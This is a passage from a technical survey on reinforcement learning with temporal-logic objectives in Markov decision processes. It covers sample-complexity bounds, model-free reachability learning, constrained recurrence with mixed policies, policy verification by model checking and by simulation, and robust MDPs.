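Their algorithm samples every state-action pair N times, identifies the maximal end components from the observed transitions, and collapses each component into a single state. From there, the agent can leave by one of the component's exits or choose "stay", which ends the run and records whether the component contains a target state. Collapsing preserves the information needed for this objective, because an agent that picks the component's actions at random visits all of its states infinitely often with probability one. The objective "visit the target infinitely often" therefore becomes "reach a component that contains a target state and choose to stay", which existing algorithms can learn.

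The algorithm can go wrong by missing a transition inside a component, or by missing an exit and mistaking a leaky set for a component. The number p limits the first risk. B limits the second, since an agent that keeps retrying an action with a one-in-a-thousand exit needs about a thousand steps to leave. The algorithm identifies all the components correctly with probability at least

$$1-|S|^2|A|\,e^{-Np}-|S||A|\,e^{-N/B}.$$

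With 100 states, 4 actions, p = 0.01 and B = 100, about 1,360 samples per pair give 95% confidence. Estimating the probabilities of reaching the components takes far more data. The full requirement is of order

$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state-action pair, apart from logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01 the second term is already a million. Wagner and colleagues put the earlier bound of Voloshin and colleagues, whose method also minimises a cost, at 1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴ per pair.

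They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. The B/ε² term comes from known results on average reward. For the 1/p term, they use an environment in which one action reaches a permanent inspection point with probability 1/2. Another action leads to an inspection point that the agent must leave, and each later attempt to return succeeds with probability β. The second action gives infinitely many visits with probability one if β is positive, however small, but if β is zero, the agent never returns and the first action is best. Every policy settles within two steps, so knowing B doesn't help. The learner has to observe a return, which takes about 1/β trials.

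These guarantees still only ensure a policy within ε of the best, not one that satisfies the specification with probability one. The number p covers only transitions inside components. If an exit leads to a good component but has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a pit, the algorithm will probably never sample the transition to the pit. Missing it lowers the satisfaction probability by only a billionth, which is negligible relative to ε but means the policy no longer satisfies the specification with probability one.

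A known lower bound p_min on all the non-zero transition probabilities closes this gap. N samples of a state-action pair then miss a given transition with probability at most e^(−N·p_min), and there are at most |S|²|A| transitions to find. With 100 states, 4 actions and p_min = 0.01, about 1,360 samples per pair reveal the whole support with 95% confidence. The graph algorithm can then compute the region where probability one is attainable. Unless the samples missed a transition, which has at most a 5% chance, the resulting policy meets the requirement with probability one, even if the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities are inaccurate. Because only the support matters, the learners of Křetínský and colleagues, which were given it from the start, could meet the requirement while still learning the rewards.

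### Learning without a known bound

An algorithm can still converge in the limit without knowing T, B or p_min. Alur and colleagues had left open whether this was possible for all of linear temporal logic, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed that it is, using the series of discounted problems described earlier. Wagner and colleagues get a similar result for their problem by rerunning their algorithm on more and more samples. With N samples per pair, they guess B = N^(1/4) and aim for ε = N^(−1/4), so the guess eventually becomes large enough and the error tends to zero.

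Every policy produced by the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues is optimal after some finite stage, which depends on the gap between the best policies and the next best. They prove a lower bound on that gap, but it is too small to help decide when to stop. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 1/10, the bound is about 10^(−58), which the algorithm's accuracy reaches at stage 193. In their 2026 tests on nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled at their final quality at a median of stage 2. The algorithm also computes upper and lower bounds on the best probability, but these took longer to converge, starting only around stage 16 on one benchmark, so a user may have an optimal policy long before there is any evidence that it is optimal.

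Those algorithms build a model of the environment, which can take a lot of memory. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, an algorithm that learns to reach a target without a model. Quasar is Q-learning with no discount factor, in which target states always have the value 1 and dead ends the value 0. It stores one estimate and one counter for each state-action pair. For 10,000 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000 of each, while a full transition table can have 400 million entries.

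Chang and Bansal have no discounting to pull the estimates towards the right answer, so they prove convergence by weighting errors according to the expected time until the run ends. The learner doesn't need this time as an input, but the time must be finite, so they assume there are no end components outside the targets and dead ends. Inside an end component, an estimate that is too high by chance can stay too high forever, because the agent always has an action that leads back to an equally overrated state.

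On the benchmarks, the version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards converged to the best value every time and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the earlier model-based method. Chang and Bansal point out that collapsing end components turns any MDP into one that satisfies their assumption. But in an unknown environment, the learner must first find these components, and Wagner and colleagues' lower bound applies to that step.

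### Settling for less than probability one

When probability one is unattainable, the owner may instead require, for example, that the agent stay safe with probability at least 0.9 and, within that limit, make success as likely as possible. Wagner and colleagues study problems of this form, which they call constrained recurrence. The agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while keeping the probability of visiting another set infinitely often at or above a threshold q. Safety fits this form if the agent can never return from an unsafe state to a safe one, because staying safe then means visiting safe states infinitely often.

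These problems can require a mixture of policies, which has not been necessary so far. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or enter a passage that leads with equal probability to its target or to an inescapable hazard. To reach the target as often as possible while staying safe with probability 0.9, it should enter the passage with probability 0.2. It then reaches the target with probability 0.1 and the hazard with probability 0.1. No memoryless policy does this, because a robot that enters with any positive probability at each step eventually enters with probability one, and a robot that never enters never succeeds. In the mixture, the robot makes one random choice at the start, then follows "always stay" with probability 0.8 or "enter" with probability 0.2 for the whole run.

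Mixing deterministic memoryless policies isn't always enough either. Suppose a robot at a junction must visit both a left room and a right room infinitely often. A deterministic memoryless policy sends it to the same room every time, whereas alternating between the rooms meets both requirements with probability one. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever some policy meets the threshold, there is an optimal mixture of two memoryless policies that may act randomly. Two deterministic policies also suffice if each has one extra bit of memory to record which set it visited last.

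The owner of a single robot may find a mixture unsatisfying. Across a fleet, 90% of the robots stay safe, as promised, but once a robot has drawn "enter", its chance of staying safe is 1/2.

### Checking a policy against a model

Given a model and a finite-memory policy, checking is much easier than learning. The policy removes all choice, so the environment, the automaton and the policy's memory together form a finite Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. The check goes as follows:

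1. Find every state of the chain that a run can reach from the start.
2. Among these, find the final components.
3. Confirm that each final component contains an accepting edge.
4. Confirm that no unsafe state is reachable, including states that a run passes through before it settles.

With probability one, a run enters one of the final components and then takes every transition inside it infinitely often. So if step 3 succeeds, the run takes accepting edges infinitely often with probability one. If a reachable final component has no accepting edge, the run gets stuck there with positive probability. Step 4 is redundant when the automaton has a trap state for safety violations, because the trap is then a final component without an accepting edge. Step 4 is necessary when the designer has enforced safety by deleting actions and the automaton covers only fairness. All four steps take time proportional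 to the size of the chain.

Here are the results for some policies in the running example, starting in W:

| Policy | Where runs settle | Accepting edge there | H reachable | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in W | W | no | no | no |
| Go from W to I, then stay | I | yes | no | yes |
| Leave W with probability 1/199, return from I at once | W and I | yes | no | yes |
| The same, if the move to I slips into H once in a million | trap | no | yes | no |

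The second and third policies both pass, although the second earns no reward. To tell them apart, the designer has to solve linear equations for the long-run fraction of steps that the chain spends on each action. These fractions give the third policy an average reward of 0.99. This calculation requires the transition probabilities, whereas the four steps require only their support.

With an automaton that guesses, the labels satisfy the requirement if the policy's guesses lead to accepting edges forever. A failed check is less conclusive, because the policy may behave correctly but guess badly. The designer can get a definite answer by repeating the check with a deterministic automaton, which may need a more complicated acceptance rule. The procedure doesn't apply to infinite-memory policies, such as the robot's policy of ever longer stays in W, because their chains are infinite. Those policies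 require a proof.

### Checking by simulation

When a neural network controls a continuous system, there is often no finite chain to analyse, and the only option is to run the policy and count successes. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes would still pass 100 independent episodes in a row with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. So 100 successes out of 100 show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. In general, n successes in n episodes show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure to show a rate below 0.1%, and about three million to show a rate below one in a million. No number of episodes can show that the rate is zero. The same limit applies to the 100% success rates in the aircraft tests.

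The rule also requires fresh episodes. If a designer trains 50 policies and picks the one that did best in testing, the results from those test episodes are biased in its favor and can't be used as evidence for it.

Even an accurate success rate over finite episodes may not show whether an agent will keep doing what its specification requires. Suppose a robot patrols W and I but has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of jamming permanently in W. An episode of 1,000 steps is free of jams with probability 0.999, and 100 such episodes in a row are all free of jams with probability 0.90. Yet the robot eventually jams with probability one, so its probability of visiting I infinitely often is zero.

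The settling time T makes a valid test possible. Perez and colleagues describe one for a fixed policy in a finite environment. The tester runs the policy many times for T steps, draws a graph of the transitions seen in each run, and checks whether the final component of that graph is accepting. The fraction of accepting runs is within 2ε of the true satisfaction probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of runs is at least

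$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 18,400 runs. For the jamming robot, T is about 4.6 million steps, so episodes of 1,000 steps were far too short. A tester who doesn't know about the jam can't discover this from the short episodes.

A lower bound on the transition probabilities can replace T. Palasamudram and colleagues use one to decide whether a simulation is stuck. If every exit has probability at least p_min, then n samples of an action miss a particular exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. With p_min = 0.01, 688 samples without an exit give 99.9% confidence that the action has none. A tester can apply this to each state where the policy seems to settle, using a stricter confidence level for each state to keep the total chance of error small.

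### When the model is slightly wrong

Like the earlier test for whether probability one is attainable, the four-step check depends only on the support, the set of transitions with nonzero probability. Errors in the sizes of those probabilities don't change the result, but a missing transition can, as the last row of the table shows.

An omission can also make the planner choose the wrong action. Alur and colleagues adapt an example in which one action keeps the agent safe forever. Changing two of the probabilities from 1 to 1 − δ, for any δ above zero, makes a different action optimal, and a policy that takes this action is certain to fail in the original environment. Discounted reward changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. For example, a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step in W has a discounted reward of 100 for γ = 0.99. If it has a one-in-a-million chance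 per step of falling into a pit where every later reward is 0, its discounted reward drops only to 99.99, but its average reward drops from 1 to 0. A missing transition can therefore invalidate both the guarantee and the calculation of how much average reward is lost by meeting the requirement.

Robust MDPs build such errors into the model. For each state and action, the designer gives a range of probabilities instead of a single set, and at every step an adversary picks values from that range after seeing the agent's action. A policy has a robust guarantee if it meets the requirement with probability one whatever the adversary picks.

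Such a guarantee usually depends on whether the range includes zero. Suppose the move from W to I succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 and otherwise leaves the robot in W. The robot eventually reaches I with probability one, whatever the adversary does. If the range is 0 to 0.95, the adversary can choose 0 every time, and the robot never arrives. If instead the move slips into H with a probability between 0 and 0.001, the adversary can choose a probability above 0, which makes entering H possible. When a transition might be absent, the designer can't rely on it for progress but has to treat it as possible when checking safety.

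Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, show how to compute the exact worst-case probability for any omega-regular requirement, as long as linear inequalities describe the ranges. For a fixed memoryless policy on the product, the calculation takes polynomial time. With Büchi acceptance it has two parts:

1. Find the sets of states in which the adversary could hold the run forever without an accepting edge.
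2. Use a linear program to find the highest probability with which the adversary can steer the run into one of these sets.

The worst-case satisfaction probability is one minus the result. If the adversary can't reach any such set, the policy meets the requirement with probability one for every model within the ranges. A designer can use this check instead of the four-step one when the model comes from measurements.

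To find the best policy, Asadi and colleagues alternate between this evaluation and improvements to the policy. They prove that the agent and the adversary each have an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless on the product, so robustness doesn't require extra memory. A more obvious method converts the problem into a game in which the adversary chooses among the corners of each range, but a range can have very many corners. In their tests, the new algorithm scaled much better than the conversion on two benchmarks where the number of possible next states grew with the problem, but the conversion was faster on a third, where that number stayed small.

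Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, examine how hard it is to decide whether a robust guarantee is possible at all, including for agents that can't see the exact state. These are some of their results for probability one:

| Requirement | Agent sees the full state | Only the adversary sees the full state |
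|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | linear time | exponential time |
| Visit a target infinitely often | quadratic time | exponential time |
| Visit a bad state only finitely often | quadratic time | undecidable |

The times in the middle column assume that the input lists every corner of every range. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in all cases. For a robot with poor sensors, an algorithm can therefore answer the question about returning to an inspection point forever, using a lot of computation, but it can't in general answer the one about eventually staying out of a bad area. Checking a given finite-memory policy against a single known model is still easy for such a robot, because the policy already includes the robot's limited view.

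Robust MDPs still require prior knowledge. Suppose the robot has moved from W to I n times without a slip. A 95% confidence range for the slip's probability then runs from 0 to about 3/n. A robust model built from the data alone has to include the slip, so the engineer can't use it to guarantee any policy that relies on the move, however large n is. To accept such a policy, the engineer needs a reason to believe either that a slip is impossible or that, if slips can happen, they are frequent enough that one would have shown up in n trials.
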